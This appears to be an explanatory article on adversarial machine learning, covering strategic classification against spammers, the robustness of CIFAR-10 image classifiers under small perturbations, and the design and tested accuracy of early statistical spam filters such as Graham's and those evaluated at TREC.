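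They preferred it to two other models. Minimax models assume that the opponent wants to harm the defender as much as possible, but fraudsters want to make money, which is not the exact opposite of what an email provider wants. The other model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. The version used for spam filters assumed that each side chooses without knowing the other's choice, an assumption that fails if spammers can test their messages on the filter.

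In Brückner and Scheffer's experiments, each filter learned from 400 old messages and then classified later mail from four collections. Their best Stackelberg filter was significantly better than a support vector machine, a standard classifier, in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. It was almost even with a filter based on a Nash equilibrium, at 16 to 14. The Stackelberg filters had little advantage on a collection that covered only a few months, and their advantage shrank as the training set grew.

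Hardt and colleagues applied the same order of play to honest people as well as cheats and called the problem strategic classification. Their example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their parents' home, which correlates with success at school. Parents who know the rule can buy books they never read to help their children get in.

The school can correct for this completely if every family has the same costs and gains. Suppose that 50 books was the best cutoff before anyone cheated, a place is worth $1,000 to every family, and a book costs $10. The school should then ask for 150 books. Only families that already have more than 50 will find it worth buying the rest, so the school admits the same children as before. Its accuracy hasn't fallen, but many families have paid for useless books. This correction wouldn't work in the spam example, where only the spammers adapt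 and a stricter threshold blocks more wanted mail.

With several features, accuracy can fall even if everyone has the same costs and gains. Hardt and colleagues considered cases where each set of features has its own price and people pay only the difference when they move to a more expensive one. People can then switch for free between sets with the same price, which makes those sets interchangeable. The best rule is a threshold on the price alone, raised by the amount that people will pay to be accepted. The highest possible accuracy, which they call the strategic maximum, is therefore that of the best rule that looks only at price, and any information in features that are free to change is lost.

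The right threshold is easy to find from examples when costs have this form. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to the strategic maximum is NP-hard. They also tested their method on 7,076 Apontador reviews, half of them spam, with simulated spammers. The method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when the spammers made only small changes and the researchers had deliberately given it the wrong costs.

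*Strategic Classification* left open whether a developer could at least find a rule that no small adjustment would improve. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find such a rule unless P = PLS, which would mean that a large family of local-search problems could be solved quickly.

Strategic behaviour can also make an easy learning problem impossible. Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, show this with people on a line who can each move a short distance. Suppose three people stand at 1⅓, 2⅓ and 3⅓. For every possible group of them, there is a rule that accepts one point per member, slightly above the whole number to that member's left, and rejects all other points. The distance above the whole number is different for every group, so if nobody moves,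 a single accepted point reveals which rule is in use. If everyone can move by up to a third of a unit, each member of the group can reach an accepted point and nobody else can, so the decisions for two of the people do not help predict the decision for the third. The paper extends this construction to a set of rules that cannot be learned from any number of examples.

Ordinary classifiers don't have this problem. Filmus and colleagues prove that learning remains possible if a formula can describe the classifier's rules and the opponent's possible moves with a fixed number of adjustable parameters and only arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. This condition covers linear classifiers, many decision trees and common neural networks.

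All these models assume that people change their features without changing the correct answer. Buying books that nobody reads fits this assumption, but private tutoring may not, because it can make a pupil a better student. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) allows for both manipulation and real improvement, so accepting a person who has really improved no longer counts as a mistake.

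### Finding a disguise by trial and error

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and studied how many test messages a spammer would need to find a disguise that changes little of the original message. The spammer can open an account that the filter protects, send messages to it and see which ones arrive. The spammer needs only one blocked message and one accepted message to start.

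Linear filters, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, are easy to probe in this way. If the features can take any numerical value, the method is as follows:

- Change the blocked message into the accepted one, one feature at a time, until the filter's decision changes. The last feature changed must matter.
- Adjust that feature by repeatedly halving the interval until the message is almost exactly at the threshold.
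- From there, find out how far each of the other features has to move to change the decision. The shorter the distance, the greater the feature's weight.
- Disguise the real message by changing only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

Ten halvings narrow an interval about a thousandfold, so at ten test messages per feature, a filter with 1,000 features would take on the order of 10,000 messages. Lowd and Meek proved that the spammer can bring the total penalty for disguising a message as close to the minimum as they like, if the penalty for changing each feature is proportional to the size of the change.

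Many spam filters record only whether a word is present, so the spammer can't search by halving. Even finding out whether a particular word can ever affect the decision is then NP-complete, but the spammer can evade the filter without knowing which words can. The spammer starts from an accepted message and removes differences from the intended spam one by one, or replaces two differences with one, as long as the message still gets through. If all differences matter equally to the spammer, the final message has at most twice as many as the accepted message closest to the intended spam.

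Lowd and Meek tried a version of this on two filters trained on 500,000 messages from Hotmail, Microsoft's email service. When the simulated spammer used a list of 1,000 common English words, the median successful attack took about 10,000 test messages on one filter and 25,000 on the other. The typical disguise required about 11% more change to the message than the minimum possible. Across all their tests, the attack could not start in 16% of attempts on one filter and 28% on the other, because no change to the body of the starting messages altered the filter's decision.

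Some classifiers would be much harder to probe. If a filter accepted only two exact messages and the spammer knew one of them, finding the other would take luck or an enormous number of attempts. Such a filter would be useless for email, but the example shows that these guarantees depend on the form of the classifier.

### Do these models exaggerate?

Real opponents have limited money and rarely know exactly how a classifier works, so a worst-case model may overstate the problem. Brückner and Scheffer provide some evidence for this. They also built a filter on the assumption that spammers want to do as much harm as possible, and it was significantly worse than their best filter in 48 comparisons and better in only 9.

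The bell-curve task also shows that preparing for the worst case can increase the total error. Suppose some spammers can move their messages by one unit and the rest never adapt. Lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.5 catches more disguised spam but blocks almost twice as much wanted mail. It reduces the total error only if more than about 58% of spam comes from adapting spammers. If they send 30% of the spam, the error is 21.0% with the old threshold and 22.4% with the new one.

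An opponent's limited money is therefore a good reason to reject models in which disguise is free, but not models that weigh its cost against the gain. An opponent's limited knowledge protects the classifier less. Hardt and colleagues point out that details of a classifier may leak and that outsiders can often infer them from its decisions. A spammer who finds a disguise can also sell it to others. Barni and Tondi proved that their security margin stays the same when both sides know the normal source only from samples.

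Opponents' ignorance of the classifier can still delay the loss of accuracy. Lowd and Meek studied spam filters that stay the same during the attack, and left open whether knowing the current filter would help against one that its developer often retrains. If the developer retrains the filter faster than spammers learn about it, its accuracy can stay above the ceiling for a fixed rule that they have had time to study. Defenders can also try to influence what opponents believe. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), people know only how likely each classifier is to be the one in use, and the defender decides how much more to reveal. Finding the best disclosure is NP-hard in general.

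The usual assumptions can also make defences look better than they are. The filter that missed only 93 spam messages relied on knowing the spammer's costs and on the spammer not expecting the filter to adapt. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) questions the further assumption that people respond with perfect rationality. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* notes that criminals need to know their own costs and gains, while defenders have to guess them.

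One way to deal with this uncertainty is to report results for a range of attacker budgets. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) calculates the cheapest set of changes that would get each phishing case past a detector, and gives the share of cases the detector would still catch at each budget. A bank that expects fraudsters to spend more next year can see how much protection it would lose.

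## How accurate are image classifiers when every input may be altered slightly?

The most robust classifier known correctly labels about 74% of CIFAR-10's small test photographs when an opponent may alter each one very slightly. It gets about 94% right when nobody alters them, and the best classifier trained only for ordinary accuracy gets 99.5%. The best accuracy on altered images has stayed near 74% since 2024. The true ceiling is probably higher, but nobody knows exactly where it is.

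### A fixed budget for the opponent

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue, so a computer stores it as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The perturbation budget is the most the opponent may change each number. The usual budget is 8, written 8/255 because researchers rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1. A value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, and the opponent may change all 3,072 values at once. Unlike the spammers in the games with costs, this opponent faces no penalty for changes within the budget and can't exceed it.

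Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right whatever the opponent does within the budget. It can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because the opponent may also leave an image alone. Nobody can try every change, so testers run attacks, programs that search for a change that causes a mistake. If the search fails, the image counts as correctly classified, so measured robust accuracy may be too high, and a better attack can lower it. The usual test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers.

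Adversarial training is the most successful defence so far. For each training image, the program searches for the permitted change that most increases the model's penalty for a mistake. It then adjusts the model to reduce the penalty on the altered images. Formally, the aim is to minimise

average over training images of (largest penalty under any permitted change).

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the common version of the search makes each training step take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The table shows some of the leaderboard's entries for CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget.

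| Year | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% |
| 2018 | Adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | With extra unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | With extra photographs and a larger network | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | With 50 million synthetic images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | With 300 million synthetic images | 93.7% | 73.7% |

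Robust accuracy rose by 22 percentage points from 2018 to 2020 but by only 8 in the next four years. The 2024 model from Bartoldson and colleagues still ranks first, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also listed it first in June 2026. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is only 42.7%.

### Defences that failed on retesting

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, names a different CIFAR-10 model as the most robust, with 75.3% robust accuracy on AutoAttack. When testers adapted their attack to this model's defence, its robust accuracy fell to 73.1%, which puts it second.

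Adapted tests lowered the accuracy of other defences much more, from 71.3% to 64.2% for one and from 18.5% to 7.4% for another. Of the 98 defended classifiers on the RobustBench list, four have a robust accuracy of 1.35% or less, hardly better than a network with no defence.

Researchers have repeatedly found such failures when re-examining published defences. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered images. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner completely defeated six of nine defences from a single conference and partly defeated a seventh. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues defeated another thirteen, whose inventors had tried to test them against adapted attacks. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, reports that AutoAttack, which needs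 no adapting, also gave lower accuracy figures than the original publications in almost all cases.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who created the leaderboard, therefore exclude some kinds of defence. Those that add randomness, for example, often make an attack's search harder without making the classifier much more robust. A high score for a new defence is weak evidence until somebody has tried to defeat that specific defence. Adversarial training has survived many such attempts, and the 2018 model still scores 44%.

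### Does robustness cost ordinary accuracy?

Robust classifiers make more mistakes on unaltered photographs. Bunzel compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones and found that their accuracy on unaltered photographs was on average 12.0 points below that of the best ordinary model. Part of this gap comes from differences in network design, since the robust models were only 7.6 points behind ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

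The loss of accuracy from adversarial training can be greater when something other than an opponent changes the picture. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network was 74% accurate on 1,000 photographs under heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks were between 22% and 39% accurate. Averaged over many kinds of corruption, though, adversarial training improves accuracy.

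In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argue that some loss of ordinary accuracy may be unavoidable. They invented a task with two classes, +1 and −1, in which each case has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly to the correct class's side of zero. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, with means of 0.03 for class +1 and −0.03 for class −1. Each is nearly useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the class 99.9% of the time.

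An opponent who can change every feature by 0.06 can hardly affect the strong feature, but can move the weak features' means from 0.03 to −0.03. The average then gives the wrong class 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the opponent.

No classifier for this task can be both 99% accurate on unaltered cases and highly robust. In 5% of unaltered cases, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones contradict it. A classifier with an error rate of 1% can get at most a fifth of these conflicts wrong, so it has to side with the weak features in at least four fifths of them. Under attack, 95% of cases look just like these conflicts, but now the strong feature is right. The classifier still sides with the weak features at least four fifths of the time, so its robust accuracy is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, if the strong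 feature is right with probability p,

robust accuracy ≤ ordinary error × p ÷ (1 − p).

At an ordinary accuracy of 96%, the limit is 76%. More data doesn't help, because the conflict is in the task itself.

Some replies attribute the loss on real photographs to a shortage of data. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) found that the gap between robust and standard training in ordinary accuracy shrinks as the training set grows. It recommends robust self-training, in which an ordinary classifier labels extra unlabelled examples and a robust one then trains on them. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that robust self-training removes the trade-off in linear regression, a simple method for predicting numbers. On CIFAR-10, the method improved both ordinary and robust accuracy at every training set size tested. But the comparison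 was with plain adversarial training, so it doesn't show that robustness no longer reduces ordinary accuracy.

According to *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026), Nakkiran proposes that a robust rule has to be more complicated than an ordinary one, and that accuracy falls when the models in use are too simple to express it. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that alters images near the boundary between classes less than other images. This is meant to improve ordinary accuracy with little effect on robustness.

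None of these replies rules out an unavoidable trade-off in some tasks. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for classes shaped like bell curves, adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy even with unlimited data. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, explain when this happens. There is no trade-off if the distance the opponent can move cases in each direction is proportional to how much the data vary in that direction, because the same rule is then best at every budget. But if every feature has the same limit, the opponent can erase the differences between classes on features whose class means are close together, so a robust classifier has to ignore information that an ordinary one would use.

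Photographs may contain such features, but a limit like the one in the invented task has not constrained today's robust classifiers. If it had, their ordinary accuracy would have fallen as their robust accuracy rose. The table shows that both rose from 2018 to 2024.

### When a mistake is unavoidable

Bhagoji and colleagues also worked out the lowest error any classifier can have against an opponent who can alter each input by a limited amount. If the opponent can turn a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a horse into the same picture, any classifier will be wrong about at least one of them. An opponent who can change each pixel value by up to β can do this if no pixel value differs by more than 2β between the photographs.

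To find the lowest possible error, pair as many cats as possible with horses in this way, using each photograph only once. If the classes are equally common,

lowest possible error = ½ × share of photographs that can be paired.

With 2,000 cats, 2,000 horses and 400 pairs, a fifth of the photographs have a partner and the lowest possible error is 10%. Bhagoji and colleagues use optimal transport to prove that some classifier always reaches this minimum. When the budget is zero, only identical photographs can form pairs, and the formula becomes the earlier one for the Bayes error, (1 − TV) ÷ 2.

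For 2,000 cat and 2,000 horse training images from CIFAR-10, the method gave an unavoidable error of zero until the budget reached about 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255 (0.031). At the usual budget, the opponent could not make any cat image in this sample identical to any horse image.

In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) extended the method to more than two classes, where comparing images in pairs is not enough. Suppose three images come from three different classes, and the opponent can make any two of them identical but not all three. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same picture can be guaranteed right on only one of the three. A classifier that chooses at random between the two classes the altered image could have come from is right half the time on each.

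Dai and colleagues measured the budget by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For the full ten-class CIFAR-10 training set, the unavoidable error was zero at distances of 1 and 2. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 is a distance of 1.74, so the result also covers the usual budget. The best classifiers with proven robustness had error rates of 60% at a distance of 1 and 80% at a distance of 2. Dai and colleagues conclude that current training methods can't fit even the training images as well as possible.

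Finding zero unavoidable error on the training images doesn't mean that perfect robust accuracy is possible on new ones. A classifier could make no errors on the training images by finding the one within 8/255 of the picture and repeating its label, but that wouldn't help with a photograph it had never seen. In the invented task of Tsipras and colleagues, for example, the true minimum error is 5%, because the opponent can shift the means of the 10,000 weak features to zero, leaving only the strong feature to go on. The pairing method would still find no unavoidable error in an ordinary sample, because any two cases will almost certainly differ in at least one weak feature by far more than the opponent can change it.

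### A projected limit near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to find out how far larger models and more data could raise robust accuracy. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the formula

loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the loss combines the penalties on altered and unaltered images. The first two terms shrink as the model and the training set grow, while E remains. They let B and E vary with the quality of the synthetic images. Even with unlimited images of perfect quality, the formula predicts a robust accuracy of only about 90%.

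The formula also helped them choose the size of the model that reached 73.7%, 2.6 points above the previous record. The 90% figure is much less certain because it lies far beyond anything they trained. It also comes from one family of networks, so E may reflect the limits of those networks rather than of the task.

Bartoldson and colleagues then compared their best model with people. AutoAttack had fooled the model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and three members of the team tried to classify the altered versions of those images. Assuming the three would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on all the altered images would be 90.5%. This is close to the formula's prediction, and the team takes the agreement as support for a limit below 100%.

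The agreement may be partly luck. The attacks targeted the network, so changes designed to fool people might have lowered the human score further. But the figures imply that the three people misclassified more than a tenth of the 2,629 images before any alteration, so the attacks did not cause all their mistakes.

Some of the altered images no longer showed their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of four judges (the three people and the language model GPT-4) named its original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, and many of the images clearly showed an object of that class. In the rest, no object was clear. The test still counts only the original class as correct, so these images lower scores much as wrong labels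 do in an ordinary test.

A classifier may still correctly identify an image that people can't recognise. A mistake is unavoidable only if the opponent could have made the same image from a photograph of another class. Classifiers can also use details that people miss. For example, the Vision Transformer identified the unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs better than human raters did. The 90% is therefore an estimate of what people can do with these images and a projection for one training method, not a proven accuracy ceiling.

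Without the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises from 90.5% to 96.5%. Larger models and more data alone are unlikely to close the gap between the network and people. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people on the full test would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Further progress therefore depends mainly on better training methods and network designs.

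## How did the first statistical spam filters work, and how accurate were they?

The first statistical spam filters learned how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, then combined the evidence from a message's words into a single score. Their inventors reported low error rates, but measured them on small collections or on their own mail. When independent testers compared dozens of filters in 2005, the best one missed 1.8% of spam at a setting that blocked one legitimate message in a thousand.

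### Why hand-written rules stalled

Before statistical filters, people wrote rules by hand to catch spam. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) reports that a rule looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in one collection and flagged only 1.2% of the legitimate mail. But Graham spent about six months writing such rules and found the last few percent of spam very hard to catch. Stricter rules also flagged more legitimate mail.

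A rule like this gives a yes or no and ignores the rest of the message. It can also have effects its author didn't foresee. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) describes a rule written to stop a flood of bounced messages after spammers forged Cormack's address. The rule blocked any message that quoted the address without Cormack's name beside it. It worked well until it blocked an embassy's reply about a visa application, because the embassy had removed the name.

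SpamAssassin, a popular free filter, combined about 800 rules by giving each one points and flagging messages whose total was above a threshold, typically 5. Graham objected that nobody knows what a point means, or therefore how many the word "sex" should get. Counting words instead gives a probability of spam, which for "sex" was 97% in Graham's mail. Counting also turned up signs that Graham had missed, such as "ff0000", the web code for bright red, which was as good an indicator of spam as any pornographic term.

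### Two filters from 1998

Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, built a filter with naive Bayes, which multiplies the evidence from separate features:

odds of spam = (spam ÷ legitimate messages overall) × ratio for feature 1 × ratio for feature 2 × …

Each ratio is the share of spam with the feature divided by the share of legitimate mail with it. If a message lacks the feature, the ratio uses the shares of spam and legitimate mail without it. The method is "naive" because it treats the features as independent within each class.

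Sahami and colleagues used the 500 features that were most informative about whether a message was spam. They chose these from words, about 35 phrases such as "only $", and about 20 other features, including the type of domain the message came from and whether it had attachments. Because losing a legitimate message is usually much worse than receiving spam, the filter blocked a message only if it calculated a probability above 99.9% that the message was spam.

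The filter was trained on 1,538 messages and tested on 251 later ones. With words alone, it caught 94.3% of the spam and flagged 6.6% of the legitimate mail. With all the features, it caught 98.3% of the spam and flagged no legitimate mail. But judging by the percentages, the test contained only 76 legitimate messages, so the filter's actual false positive rate could have been almost 4%.

In a more realistic test, the filter learned from one user's mail of the previous year and then classified the mail that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of 45 spam messages and flagged 3 of 177 legitimate ones as spam. One was a spam message that someone had forwarded to the user, and the other two were unimportant news stories. Sahami and colleagues concluded that such a filter was ready for practical use.

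Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin presented another naive Bayes filter at the same conference. According to *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003), it caught 92% of spam with a false positive rate of 1.16%. At that rate, someone who receives 50 legitimate messages a day would lose about four a week.

### Graham's algorithm

Graham learned of the 1998 papers only after publishing a similar method in August 2002. It works as follows:

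1. Collect about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. Split them into words, including the headers (the sender, subject and routing information) and any web code.
2. Count how often each word occurs in each collection, and double the count for legitimate mail. Ignore words whose two counts then add up to less than five.
3. Divide each count by the number of messages in its collection. A word's spam probability is its spam figure divided by the sum of its two figures, but never below 0.01 or above 0.99. A word the filter has no figure for gets 0.4.
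4. In a new message, pick the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5.
5. Combine their probabilities p₁ to p₁₅ into one:

P = (p₁ × … × p₁₅) ÷ (p₁ × … × p₁₅ + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p₁₅)).

6. Treat the message as spam if P is above 0.9.

Suppose an email reads "Free delivery. Order before Tuesday." The table uses invented counts and leaves out the email headers, so there are only five words to combine.

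| Word | Count in spam | Count in legitimate mail | Doubled | Probability | Odds of spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 720 | 40 | 80 | 0.90 | 9 |
| delivery | 160 | 20 | 40 | 0.80 | 4 |
| order | 240 | 40 | 80 | 0.75 | 3 |
| before | 200 | 100 | 200 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Tuesday | 20 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | ⅓ |

The five probabilities multiply to 0.0675, and the five values of 1 − p multiply to 0.001875. P is therefore 0.0675 ÷ (0.0675 + 0.001875), or 97%, and the filter blocks the message. Multiplying the odds in the last column gives 36 to 1, which is also a probability of 97%.

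Doubling the legitimate counts makes the filter less likely to block wanted mail. It halves the spam odds for each of these five words, so the combined odds would have been 32 times higher without it. The formula also treats spam and legitimate mail as equally common. Graham left out the actual proportion of spam because it changed from hour to hour.

### Why the scores are so extreme

The multiplication is correct only if the words are independent within each class, but words come in phrases. Suppose "delivery" is just as common in legitimate mail as in spam among messages containing "free". Then "delivery" adds no evidence, so its odds should be 1 instead of 4. The total falls from 36 to 9, a probability of 90%, so the filter should let the message through.

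The exaggeration grows with the number of words. Fifteen words with a probability of 0.75 each give odds of more than 14 million to 1. If all fifteen come from a standard paragraph that people always copy whole, they provide no more evidence than one word, and the correct odds are 3 to 1.

In one spam message that Graham describes as typical, all fifteen words had the maximum probability of 0.99. The formula turns this into odds of about 10³⁰ to 1, which is far more certainty than 8,000 messages could justify. Graham also gives an unusual example in which seven words pointed towards spam and eight pointed away from it, and the message scored 0.9027, just over the threshold. He found that the exact threshold hardly mattered because few messages scored near the middle.

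Sahami and colleagues also doubted their filter's probabilities because of the independence assumption. But a filter can still classify a message correctly with an exaggerated score, as long as the score falls on the correct side of the threshold.

### One user's mail

Graham's first filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and flagged none of about 4,000 legitimate ones. It was trained and tested on his own mail. Graham received many messages containing the word "Lisp", a programming language, and no spam that mentioned it, so the word was strong evidence that a message was legitimate. He recommended training a separate filter for every user, so this was a fair test of his proposal, but the results are a poor guide to how well one filter would work for a whole company.

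By January 2003 Graham had made the filter distinguish between capital and small letters and between different parts of a message. For example, "free" had a spam probability of 98% in the subject line but 65% in the body. In one month, the new filter missed four of about 1,750 spam messages and flagged three legitimate messages as spam. One of those three was an email from Egypt written entirely in capitals. The filter had counted each capitalised word as separate evidence, although writing in capitals is a single feature.

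Graham counted five false positives among about 7,740 legitimate messages, or 0.06%. The count excludes four debatable cases, such as messages that reached Graham because of a mistyped address. Including them would nearly double the rate. Graham didn't trust the figure, because the sample was small and some of the errors looked easy to fix.

Graham suggested five reasons why Pantel and Lin's filter had done worse:

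- It learned from only 160 spam and 466 legitimate messages.
- It ignored the headers, which Graham thought was probably the most important difference.
- It reduced words to their roots, so that "mailing" and "mailed" both became "mail".
- It used every word instead of the fifteen most telling ones, so a long, innocent-sounding story could outweigh the sales pitch at the end.
- It had no bias against false positives.

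Graham had not rerun the older filter, so these are informed guesses. Results from Sahami and colleagues give some support to the point about headers. When they added the sender's domain type and other non-text features, their filter caught 98.3% of spam, up from 94.3%, and its four remaining false positives disappeared.

### Giving every filter the same mail

These figures cannot be compared fairly because each filter classified different mail. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations backed by the US government, ran a common test from 2005 to 2007. In the basic version, each filter received messages one at a time in the order they had arrived. It labeled each message as spam or legitimate and gave it a score, then received the correct label before the next message, as if its user reported every mistake immediately.

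*The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) reports on 53 filters and 318,482 messages. Three of the four message collections were private mailboxes, which stayed with their owners during testing. The public collection combined about 39,000 legitimate messages, mostly from the energy company Enron, with about 53,000 spam messages. The organisers altered most of the spam to look as if it had been sent to Enron's staff.

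The organisers also had to correct the labels. One user, Mr. X, had reported an earlier filter's mistakes, but 421 spam messages were still labelled "legitimate". Cormack and Lynam explain in *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* that these errors would have made the best filters' false positive rates look more than ten times too high. They found such errors by running several filters and re-examining every message that any filter classified differently from its label.

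The table shows results for the public collection. The first two columns of figures use each filter's own threshold, and the last uses a threshold that blocks 0.1% of legitimate mail.

| Filter | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam missed | Spam missed at 0.1% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression filter | 0.23% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| SpamAssassin, statistical part only | 0.25% | 1.29% | 2.6% |
| CRM114 | 2.56% | 0.15% | 2.6% |
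| SpamProbe | 0.15% | 2.11% | 2.8% |
| Bogofilter | 0.01% | 10.47% | 3.4% |
| SpamBayes | 0.26% | 4.10% | 6.9% |

At the same false positive rate, CRM114 and Bogofilter catch almost the same amount of spam. CRM114 seems to catch far more when each filter uses its own threshold, but most of that difference comes from CRM114's threshold labeling mail as spam more readily.

No filter matched Graham's claim of catching 99.5% of spam with less than 0.03% false positives. The compression filter missed 9.9% of spam when it blocked 0.01% of legitimate mail and 1.8% when it blocked 0.1%. At 0.03%, it must therefore have missed at least 1.8%, more than three times the 0.5% Graham reported. The mixture of many people's mail in the public collection doesn't explain the gap, because filters also fell short on the three private mailboxes, where the lowest miss rates of any filter were 2.5%, 5.4% and 10.8%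 with 0.1% of legitimate mail blocked.

Graham's own filter wasn't in the test, and his mail may have been easier to sort. But Cormack concluded that common open-source filters worked well, though "not nearly so well or nearly so poorly as reported elsewhere".

### Filtering by compression

The compression filter, by Andrej Bratko and Bogdan Filipič of the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, was the surprise of 2005. Compression software saves space by predicting each character from the ones before it and using fewer bits for characters it predicts well:

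bits for a character = −log₂(its predicted probability).

The filter keeps one prediction model for spam and another for legitimate mail, and checks which model would compress a new message into fewer bits. If the spam model gives the next letter a probability of 0.9 and the other model gives it 0.1, the letter takes 0.15 bits under the first and 3.3 under the second. The filter adds up these differences over the whole message.

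This method doesn't have to treat words as independent. After "free deliv", both models predict "ery" with near certainty, so those letters add almost nothing to the score. That may partly explain its success. Across all four collections, a random spam message scored below a random legitimate one 0.05% of the time, less than half the rate of any other group's best filter.

### A plateau, but not a ceiling

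The filters' error rates in 2005 fell quickly at first and then levelled off, yet other methods soon did better. *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) reports results on newer mail from two of the same users. The best filter's ranking error (1 − AUC) was 0.036% for one user, down from 0.045% the year before, and 0.13% for the other, down from 0.23%. The compression filter was still strong but no longer dominant. Different mail could account for some of the improvement, although Cormack judged the new collections no harder than the old ones.

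The 2006 test also included a less attentive user, whose corrections reached the filter about 1,000 messages late. With this delay, the ranking error of OSBF-Lua, arguably the best filter that year, rose from 0.054% to 0.167% on the English public collection.

*TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2007) describes a further test in which some users never reported mistakes. That year, the CRM114 team compared its main method, almost unchanged since 2003, with a support vector machine, which was two to three times more accurate.

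People don't always agree on what spam is, which makes it hard to measure how much further filters could improve. In *Email Spam Filtering*, Cormack cites a researcher who carefully labelled the same 1,900 messages twice and labelled three of them, or 0.16%, differently the second time. Hotmail users mislabelled about 3% of their own messages, and volunteers who judged other people's mail on a website disagreed about 10% of the time. The compression filter wrongly blocked 0.4% of legitimate mail and missed 1.2% of spam over all four collections, so it was already more accurate than the labels ordinary users would have supplied to test it.

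## What happened to spam filters once spammers adapted?

Spammers learned to get past filters that classify messages by their words. Large email providers still report blocking almost all spam, because they retrain their filters constantly and also consider who sent a message and how other recipients reacted to it. Language models have since made innocent-sounding text easy to produce, so filters now depend more on information about the sender and recipients' reactions.

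### Two forecasts

In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham concluded that spammers who knew exactly how his word-counting filter worked would have to make their messages indistinguishable from each recipient's ordinary mail to get past it. They could include little more than a neutral sentence and a link, which would sell less than a sales pitch. Even then, the headers or the web address might reveal that the message was spam.

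Four months later, in *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, Graham (2002) estimated how much filters could cut spammers' income. One spammer charged $22,000 to mail 250 million addresses. If filters cut responses by a factor of 100, the same mailing would be worth $220, which Graham doubted would cover its costs. But perhaps only 15 people in a million respond to spam, and Graham suspected that they were the least likely to train a filter. He therefore urged the big email providers to supply filters already trained on all their users' mail.

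In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported that his filter still caught more than 99.7% of spam. Most tricks had made spam easier to catch. In his mail, "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848 (odds of about 65 to 1), while "V1agra" had 0.9998 (5,000 to 1). The gap was unusually wide because people often wrote to him about spam. Random dictionary words made little difference. Most of the spam he missed was the kind he had predicted, a little plain text and a link. The only trick he expected to work was rewriting the whole message in less suspicious language, which spammers' software couldn't do and which he said would take AI.

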